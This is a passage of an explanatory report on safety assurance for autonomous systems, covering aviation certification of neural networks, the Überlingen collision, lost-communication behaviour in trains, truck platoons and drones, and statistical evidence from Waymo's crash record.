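The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, after the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

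A monitor could in principle bring more networks within these limits. Conventional aviation practice sometimes lets designers develop a component to a lower level if an independent component protects against its errors. A level A monitor might then guard a level C network, even in a function whose failure would be catastrophic. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction merely because the network is one part of a larger system. They list runtime monitors among the methods developers are exploring to comply. How much credit a monitor will receive in certifying a Simplex design is still unsettled.

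The FAA has started with individual projects instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes meets the existing rules. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, one step below the European limit. The pilot can ignore a poor recommendation.

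## What happens when systems lose contact with one another?

A monitor that keeps one aircraft safe may still fail to prevent a collision, because the result also depends on what the other aircraft does. On the night of 1 July 2002, two airliners with working collision-avoidance equipment collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had followed the air traffic controller's instructions, while the other had followed those from its equipment.

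### The Überlingen collision

A Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing routes, and one controller in Zurich was handling both. The sequence below combines *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigators, the BFU, with the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

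| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe got an automatic alert about the two aircraft, but could not reach Zurich by phone |
| 50 | TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, announced nearby traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both crews descended |
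| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction |
| 19 | He told the Tupolev's crew about traffic ahead to the right, but the Boeing was coming from the left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent", which the controller did not notice |
| 8 | TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

The TCAS units in two aircraft exchange radio messages so that they never advise both crews to climb or both to descend. That exchange worked, but TCAS did not send its advice to the ground, so the controller could learn of it only from the pilots. When the Boeing's crew reported it, a third aircraft was calling him on another frequency.

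Either set of instructions would probably have prevented the collision. According to the FAA, the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by impact, so it would also have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both crews were doing what their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller, while the Boeing's operator followed FAA guidance that gave priority to TCAS. The BFU listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes.

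Investigators also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, whose managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. Maintenance work had disabled the phone lines and the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen, and he did not know the alert was off. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

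### The rule that changed

Aviation authorities had already received a warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a controller confused their flight numbers and one crew followed his instruction instead of its TCAS advice. Japanese investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, then strengthened its procedures, as its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes. Pilots should follow a TCAS advisory even if the controller's instructions conflict with it, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. From 27 November 2003, airlines' operations manuals also had to cover collision-avoidance policy and training. Once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the last clearance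 (ICAO, 2002).

The order of priority is now clear, but many crews still don't follow it. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the controllers' federation, summarises a year of European radar data. Crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%. For advisories to climb or descend, the rate of opposite reactions was 22%, according to FlightGlobal. The study could not directly determine how much this reduced safety, but it is a poor result for a safeguard that depends on both crews responding as expected. An assurance case should use measured figures like these rather than assume that pilots obey the rule.

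Engineers also changed the equipment. Version 7.1 of TCAS, published in 2008, can reverse its advisories in more situations where two aircraft are climbing or descending together. Some Airbus autopilots can also follow the advisories automatically.

### Why safe parts can be unsafe together

*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) points out that combining safe systems does not automatically produce a safe whole. Each manufacturer can vouch only for its own part, and only if its assumptions about the others hold. Two assumptions failed at Überlingen. The designers of TCAS had assumed that crews would follow it, and the controller had assumed that the Boeing would stay level.

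Such assumptions can fail because of conflicting authority or stale data. A car at 25 m/s travels 50 metres in two seconds, so a position report that arrives two seconds late is wrong by 50 metres, even if it was accurate when the car sent it. Receivers therefore need to know when the sender took the measurement and how old a message may be before they stop using it.

Many units can also react in the same way at once. Suppose a radio mast fails and 30 delivery drones lose their links at the same moment. Each follows its lost-link plan correctly and arrives home with 10 minutes of battery left. If the depot can land one drone a minute, 10 can land there and the other 20 have to land somewhere else. A test with a single drone would not have revealed this problem. San Francisco's robotaxis had a similar problem when hundreds of them encountered dark traffic signals on one evening, and a team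 of AI agents running the same model could also all make the same mistake.

### Trains and movement authority

Railways handle lost contact by limiting how far a train may travel on each permission to move. On lines that use the European Train Control System with radio signalling, a control centre sends each train a movement authority, which allows it to travel as far as a stated point. A computer on board works out where the train has to start braking to stop before that point, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't.

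A train can safely keep moving through a short break in communication. At 40 m/s (144 km/h), a train that slows by 0.5 m/s every second needs 1,600 metres to stop. If it is authorised to travel another 5 km, it can continue for 85 seconds without a new message before it has to brake. Old information about the train in front is usually safe to use too, because that train has only moved farther away. However, equipment on that train or beside the track must confirm that the train has not left any wagons behind.

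But the centre may need to withdraw an authority, for example if a lorry gets stuck on a level crossing, and a train that has lost contact will not receive the message. Railways can therefore make a train brake if it has received no valid message within a set time limit. With a limit of 20 seconds, the train in the example would travel 800 metres before braking and a total of 2,400 metres before stopping. A shorter limit would protect the lorry better but stop trains at every gap in radio coverage.

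This approach works because a stationary train is normally safe and the centre can keep other trains away from it, but it delays passengers. In October 2022, saboteurs cut cables that carried the German railway's radio network, and trains across northern Germany stood still for about three hours. Staff can get trains moving again by authorising drivers to proceed slowly, but that replaces the automatic protection with procedures that people rarely practise.

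### Platoons of trucks

Trucks in a platoon drive close together to save fuel. When their radios fail, they have to increase the distance between them, because they cannot simply stop on a motorway.

Suppose the trucks travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a gap of 0.3 seconds, or 7.5 metres. If two trucks brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap equal to its speed multiplied by its delay in braking. When the truck in front brakes, it sends a radio message that keeps this delay well below 0.3 seconds. Without the message, the truck behind has to detect the braking with its own radar, which might take 0.6 seconds and require a gap of 15 metres.

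The trucks also use the radio to agree on how hard the leader may brake. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower can manage only 5 m/s², the follower needs about 10 metres more to stop. The designers might therefore have the trucks widen their gap to 1.5 seconds, or 37.5 metres, when messages stop. That gap covers both the slower reaction and the weaker brakes, with about 12 metres to spare.

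A truck that drives 3 m/s slower than the one ahead needs 10 seconds to open the extra 30 metres, and for about the first 6 seconds the gap is still too short for it to rely on radar alone. The leader should avoid braking hard during this period, so it has to detect that contact has been lost. If the trucks behind normally acknowledge its messages, it can infer the loss when the acknowledgements stop.

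Gaps are harder to open in long platoons. If all the gaps opened at that rate together, the last truck in a platoon of four would have to slow to 16 m/s, and the last truck in a platoon of ten would have to drive backwards. The gaps in the longer platoon must therefore open more slowly or one after another. Radio jamming could affect every platoon on the road at once. If they all widened their gaps, a lane of 16.5-metre trucks that carried 3,750 an hour at the short gap could carry about 1,670 at the long one, which might cause a traffic jam.

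Schneider and colleagues suggest using the same adjustment when contact is good but a truck's sensor detections are uncertain. The platoon would lengthen its gaps only as much as the current uncertainty required, rather than always keeping the gaps needed for the worst case.

### Drone traffic management

Drones flying beyond their operators' sight need protection that still works after part of it has failed. Before take-off, operators submit flight plans to software services, which compare them to find conflicts (strategic conflict detection). During the flight, a service checks whether each drone is keeping to its plan (conformance monitoring). ASTM (2021) standardises both functions. NASA's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* adds alerts about conflicts that develop in the air.

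Suppose drone A takes off at 10:00 and should cross another route 3.6 km away at 10:04. Its operator reserves the crossing from 10:03 to 10:05, so drone B gets 10:06. A headwind slows A from 15 to 10 m/s, so it will also arrive at 10:06. Conformance monitoring detects that A is late, and B's operator can hold B back. If the monitoring service has failed, nobody receives the warning, and the drones have to detect and avoid each other with onboard equipment.

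When a data service fails, drones in the air are generally safer finishing their planned flights, while operators stop launching new ones. Turning for home is the usual response to a lost radio link, but if every drone did this, each would leave the plan that had kept it away from the others. The plans become less useful as delays build up, so following them can work during a short failure but cannot replace the service.

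### The proposed US rules

Most drone flights beyond visual line of sight in the United States depend on individual waivers and exemptions. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules. Part 108 would cover these flights, mostly at or below 400 feet, and Part 146 would cover the companies that supply data services. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* sets out duties under the proposed rules.

| Drone operators | Data service providers |
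|---|---|
| Get approval for the area and state roughly how many flights they plan each day | Get FAA approval after vetting and testing |
| Ensure radio coverage and have procedures for losing contact with a drone | Meet industry consensus standards |
| Report lost contact, and any failure of a data service | Keep test data and records of software changes |

Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* compares the providers' status to that of flight schools, which the FAA also certifies. The FAA already requires providers that offer conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted test system, according to its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*.

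An operator could also act as its own data provider. This removes a link between companies that can fail, but a single fault could then disable both the operator's flight planning and its drones' supervision. The duty to report service failures would help the FAA learn how often that happens.

### Who gives way?

Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that regularly broadcasts their location, and the proposal would require drones to always yield to them. Its most disputed provision would give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft without ADS-B Out or an approved alternative, except in busy controlled airspace, over the most densely populated areas, or when the aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

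More than half of about 3,100 comments discussed this provision, according to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Some commenters said it would confuse pilots because the rules would change from place to place, and many doubted that crewed aircraft could yield in practice. In *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), the agricultural pilots' association NAAA argued that many of the proposal's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

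The pilots have a strong point about visibility. FAA guidance has long allowed 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of the way. If a crop-spraying aircraft at 60 m/s meets a drone at 20 m/s head-on, the pilot would have to spot the drone a kilometre away. At that distance, a drone two metres wide looks as small as a two-millimetre object a metre from the eye.

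Drones could carry equipment that detects aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but some commenters said it was prohibitively expensive and that nobody had adequately proven its safety value. The FAA had proposed to require it only in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Many commenters preferred to make every low-flying aircraft broadcast its position, perhaps with a cheap portable device. Others objected that drone operators, as newcomers, should pay more of the cost. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the burden on pilots.

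Broadcasting can also fail silently. Suppose a helicopter's transmitter stops working and the pilot doesn't notice. The pilot expects the drone to yield, but the drone can't detect the helicopter, so neither gives way. As at Überlingen, each side would be following a rule that works only if the other side has the same information. If the data service uses the same broadcast, it won't detect the helicopter either. ICAO has warned that a single failure like this could affect both the systems that keep aircraft apart and those that prevent collisions at the last moment.

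In January 2026, the FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal for 14 days. It asked, among other things, whether existing devices can alert users when the devices stop working. Such an alert would let the pilot act on the fault, but it would not make the helicopter easier for the drone to detect.

A Government Accountability Office report identified gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), but the text is not public. The FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline for the final rule, and the White House review was still going on the next day (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline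 for Part 108 Rule*).

### Conditional safety certificates

Rules for aircraft can assign priorities in advance because authorities know which kinds of aircraft will meet. But machines from different manufacturers may have to cooperate in combinations their designers never tested. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) records that Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates for this problem in 2013.

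An ordinary certificate confirms that a machine is safe for a stated use. A conditional certificate lists several guarantees, each with the conditions it depends on, in a form that a computer can check during operation. Experts or an authorised body must still examine the safety argument behind the certificate before anyone uses the machine. Some conditions concern guarantees from other machines. Other conditions require what *WAP* (2021) calls runtime evidence, such as a temperature reading or a self-test with a yes-or-no result.

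Schneider and colleagues use the example of a tractor pulling a baler, a machine that gathers cut hay into bales. The baler can control the tractor's speed and steering, so an error in either machine could make the tractor accelerate unexpectedly. With invented figures, the certificates could work like this:

| Tractor's self-test | Tractor's guarantee | What the baler may do |
|---|---|---|
| Both brake circuits work | It responds to a stop command within 1 second | Control the tractor at up to 15 km/h |
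| One brake circuit works | It responds within 2 seconds | Control the tractor at up to 7.5 km/h |
| No valid result, or messages have stopped | None | Nothing, and the driver takes over |

In the first two rows, the tractor travels about 4.2 metres before it responds. The tractor checks its own conditions and sends the resulting guarantee to the baler, which then selects its speed limit. Without such guarantees, the baler's manufacturer would have to assume the slowest tractor on the market and limit every combination to its speed.

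One machine has to lead. In the example, the baler's manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole cooperation and analyses the hazards of the two machines together. This avoids the conflict of authority at Überlingen, where the controller and TCAS both directed the same aircraft. The last row still depends on a driver in the cab. A driverless tractor would need its own fallback, such as ignoring commands more than half a second old and stopping.

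The method handles only variations that the engineers foresaw. If wet grass doubles the stopping distance and no condition covers wet grass, both machines will confirm guarantees that are no longer true. Manufacturers also need common formats for exchanging guarantees, and Schneider and colleagues call the lack of them a significant obstacle.

Tests so far have been small. The researchers, at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE, have studied the certificates for more than ten years. They have also built a companion program that estimates the risk of the current situation from features such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of others. After a proof of concept, they applied the program in a distributed logistics system. This shows that engineers can build such checks and run them in working machines, but learning how often a check would wrongly approve an unsafe combination would take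 much longer experience with machines from many manufacturers. The certificates are closer to ordinary practice than the risk estimates because they use simple yes-or-no logic that engineers can verify with existing methods. The researchers consider it an open question whether equally effective safety measures exist for the AI models that may estimate risk.

### A safety argument for several systems

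The July 2026 edition of the York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues still leaves out collaborating systems, so a drone fleet needs an argument of its own. For the drones in the earlier examples, it would have to add claims like these:

| Added claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| No drone acts on information older than a stated limit | Tests in which engineers delay, drop and reorder messages |
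| Everyone applies the same priority when instructions conflict | A comparison of all operators' manuals and software, and records of real encounters |
| Landing sites, radio channels and staff can cope if all drones react together | Surge calculations and a drill with the whole fleet |
| No single fault removes both planned separation and onboard detection | An analysis of shared transmitters, power supplies and software |
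| The fleet stays safe while only some drones have lost contact | Simulations with different mixtures of connected and disconnected drones |

A mix of connected and disconnected drones is probably the easiest case to overlook. A company can test its drones with the data service on and then off, and they may pass both times. But 10 drones that can each be connected or disconnected have 1,024 possible combinations, and those tests cover only two. If the drones belong to several competing companies, no single company can test the rest, so the companies or the regulator must first decide who is responsible for arguing that the drones are safe in those combinations.

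## How much evidence is enough?

No company can test its cars or drones in every combination of conditions, but it can operate them and count the failures. A count of zero doesn't rule out risk, because a dangerous car can by chance run for a while without failing. Statistics can put an upper limit on how dangerous a car with no recorded failures could be.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of causing a death in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. When pn equals 3, this chance is about 5%. A car with a death rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. After a million miles without a death, the bound is 3 deaths per million miles, about 275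 times the death rate for American drivers.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

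Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If its true death rate were 20% lower, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Testing the rates of more common events takes much less driving. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough for the simple bound. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever other methods they used.

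### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation's target is much stricter. Each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems. They then assumed that there are about 100 kinds of potentially catastrophic system failure on an airliner, and divided the risk equally among them.

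A target of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if 1,000 aircraft had a system that just met this target, the chance of at least one such failure over 30 years would be about 10%. But showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours by the 3/n rule, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation for a single aircraft.

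In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a computer that is allowed one failure per billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait on average over a million years to observe one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli then asked whether developers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and later ones take longer to find. Even if the trend continued perfectly, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

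Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Some software may well be this reliable, but engineers cannot demonstrate it in advance by testing alone.

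### Design assurance levels

Aviation fills the gap with rules about how developers work. The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A, the strictest, and 26 for level D. Developers of level A software must trace every requirement to the code and show that their tests exercise each condition in each decision. The standard does not assign a failure rate to software that meets these objectives. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

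Littlewood and Strigini had earlier described the approach to certification as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it has been achieved, and adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still found this unsatisfactory. Good practice makes faults less likely, but they thought the industry had collected little hard evidence of how much less likely.

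A 1993 paper gives a formula for estimating the chance that a development method's next product will meet its target, based on the method's past successes. If all n earlier products met their targets and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. Engineers usually know more than this about a method, so the formula is too pessimistic for a small change to a proven design. It is more realistic for a new kind of software, such as a neural network that drives a car.

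### Conservative Bayesian inference

Road miles can be stronger evidence when engineers already have good reasons to trust the design. Bayesian inference combines the miles with those reasons, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and engineers rarely have grounds for that much detail. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the few beliefs they can defend and assume the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs.

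In an example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, engineers are 90% confident before any road test that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Their confidence might come from verifying a simple monitor that can stop the car. They want to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The calculation goes like this:

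1. In the least favourable case, the car is either exactly 100 times safer (90%) or very slightly worse than a human driver (10%). The odds in its favour are 9 to 1.
2. For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1.
3. A car that is 100 times safer would have a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. A car at the human rate would have a 47% chance.
4. A clean record over that distance multiplies the odds by 99/47, or about 2.1, which raises them from 9 to 19.

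The engineers therefore need 69 million miles instead of 275 million. The same formula shows how much depends on their initial confidence.

| Confidence before road testing | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the engineers already have all the confidence they want, so they don't need the road test. The method prevents them from making optimistic assumptions about the failure rates they know least about, but it cannot show whether the 90% was justified, so an assessor should spend at least as much effort on that figure as on the mileage.

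With 90% initial confidence, a single death sharply raises the distance the formula requires, to about 1.6 billion miles. The least favourable assumption is then that the good version of the car is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car is not that version.

### Simulation

Zhao and colleagues note that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. If simulated miles counted the same as real ones, 10 billion miles without a death would put the upper bound on Waymo's death rate at about 1/36 of the human rate.

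Developers mostly simulate selected scenarios rather than ordinary driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 100,000 miles, and the simulated car hits the pedestrian in 2 of 1,000 variations. The developers would estimate one such collision in 50 million miles. This estimate could be wrong if pedestrians step out more often than the developers think or move differently from the simulated ones. If the real camera misses people in heavy rain and the simulator leaves this out, the true collision rate could be 20 in 1,000 encounters.

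Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible, but that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment, and the program that judges the results, could be trusted. If an inaccurate simulator could hide a serious fault, and engineers are only 99% sure that theirs is accurate enough, simulated miles alone can never make them more than 99% sure that the car is safe. They have to raise their confidence in the simulator by other means, for instance by repeating real drives in it and comparing the results.

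Simulation is most convincing when the scenario really happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are good evidence about crashes that humans cause, but they don't show which new crashes the software might cause, because records of human crashes don't include those that only a driverless car would have.

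### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so developers can measure their rate sooner. A typical measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. If one in 1,000 encounters with a time to collision below one second ended in an injury, and a fleet had 500 such encounters in a million miles, developers would expect one injury every 2 million miles.

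This ratio comes from human drivers and may not hold for software. A computer that controls its speed precisely might pass close to other road users without much danger. It might also drive straight at something it has not detected, and its own log would then contain no near miss.

In California, companies testing with a safety driver also count disengagements, the occasions when the driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. The number can fall because the software handles common difficulties better, even though the rare ones that kill people remain.

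### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) announced this update on 24 September. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that the company publishes, and the ranges leave out any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

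| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The range is widest for serious injuries because it is based on only three crashes. If Waymo's cars drove the same distance again with the same underlying risk, they could easily have one such crash or six. These ranges account for chance, but not for errors in the benchmark.

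Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt, including people outside its car.

The company also corrects for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the human rate by almost half. The 32% figure is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

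The results differ between cities mainly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five areas, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore appears to do best in San Francisco, where its rate is 90% below the benchmark. An error in a city's benchmark would greatly change that city's result.

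Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. The advantage is much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 against a predicted 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

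During those years, driverless-car companies had to report even minor contacts, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The institute's researchers therefore read the companies' reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes across all companies, including 64 that involved a Waymo car operating without a driver.

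Some of these judgements may be wrong, but human drivers would have had about 203 reportable crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have had to overlook about 140 Waymo crashes to reverse the result. The range for the reduction, allowing only for chance, is roughly 60% to 76%.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024 and the sample was small. By June 2026 the company had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. This is a different measure, but it suggests the early result was mostly chance.

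San Francisco is harder to explain because it has the best result of the five areas in Waymo's injury figures but the weakest of the three larger samples here. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the data may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If the city's police record fewer minor crashes than other forces do, its human drivers would look safer than they are. The institute did find 81% fewer injury crashes across all four cities, close to Waymo's own figure.

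*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This suggests that other drivers cause most of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes, although a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to one.

The institute's analysis is independent, but the mileage comes from Waymo. Companies do not have to publish their driverless miles, and Waymo's competitors choose not to, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also say that their method of reading each report is unsustainable as fleets grow.

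### Which human drivers?

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars without modern safety equipment. Streetsblog USA therefore considers it far too low a standard. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

Insurance data resolve part of the objection. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. The age of human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference. How Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver remains unknown.

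An empty robotaxi also has no driver or passenger to injure. This may account for some of the reduction in injuries, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

### When the software changes

Waymo accumulated its 271 million miles using many versions of its software. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad it might be. Strictly, then, the mileage count restarts at zero with each release.

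How much this matters depends on the outcome. Waymo (2026) says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a new release with no crashes of a given type would need the following times to show, by the 3/n rule, that it is no worse than human drivers.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Less than 2 days |
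| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Death (US average) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

If an update made ordinary injury crashes as common for Waymo's cars as they are for human drivers, Waymo could discover this quickly, but people would be hurt before it did. A software release would probably be out of date long before it had driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths.

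Miles driven by an old version still provide some evidence about a new version if the two are similar. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this case. Suppose the old version has driven 271 million miles without a death, and engineers began with the same 90% confidence in it. If they are 95% sure that the new version is no worse, the formula requires about 22 million death-free miles from it. If they are only 80% sure, it requires about 160 million. Engineers therefore need good evidence that the update did no harm before they can rely heavily on the earlier miles.

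Waymo answers that it evaluates every release against acceptance criteria before deployment, and that it pools crash data across versions because smaller samples would be less informative. Its crash record serves as a check on that evaluation process. This is reasonable, but the record reflects how well the process worked on average over past releases, and one bad release could still get through.

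### Risks that an average hides

A low average risk can hide a high risk to a small group. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 in the human benchmark. Suppose wheelchair users were injured in 1% of the benchmark crashes, or about one. If 3 of Waymo's 7 crashes had injured wheelchair users, the cars would be three times as dangerous to them as human drivers, yet the overall reduction would still be 93%. With such small numbers, nobody could be sure the difference was real. Tests aimed at a particular group can detect such a problem much sooner than crash statistics.

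The same applies to unusual places. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so its published crash reductions apply only to surface streets. The company says the closed-lane incidents that led to California's freeway ban caused no collisions, so a crash rate would not have included them on any road.

The 3/n rule also assumes that failures are independent. That is roughly true of human drivers, but thousands of robotaxis share the same software and data services. A fault that appears only during an earthquake could cause no crashes in 271 million miles and then dozens in an hour. For this kind of risk, the number of earthquakes the fleet has operated through matters more than its mileage.

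### Deaths

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, 271 million miles would involve about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for Waymo's city streets.

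The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, though this assumes that robotaxis' serious crashes are about as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. Robotaxis keep to the speed limit, which should make their crashes less deadly. But a car that failed to recognise a person lying in the road might have few crashes, most of them fatal.

### Harm without a crash

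A robotaxi can also harm people without a collision. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, by the journalist Andrew J. Hawkins, describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes, and notes that such events rarely appear in crash data. A stalled Waymo also delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power failure. A patient's death caused by such a delay would not count in the company's crash rate.

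Waymo says its figures include collisions in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. The figures therefore cover the danger a stopped car poses to other drivers, but not the danger to a patient whose ambulance it delays. Cities would need to record how long robotaxis delay emergency crews and compare this with the delays human drivers cause. A company could then set a limit on such delays in its assurance case, alongside the other indicators it tracks in service.

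## What must the assurance case show, and how can it mislead?

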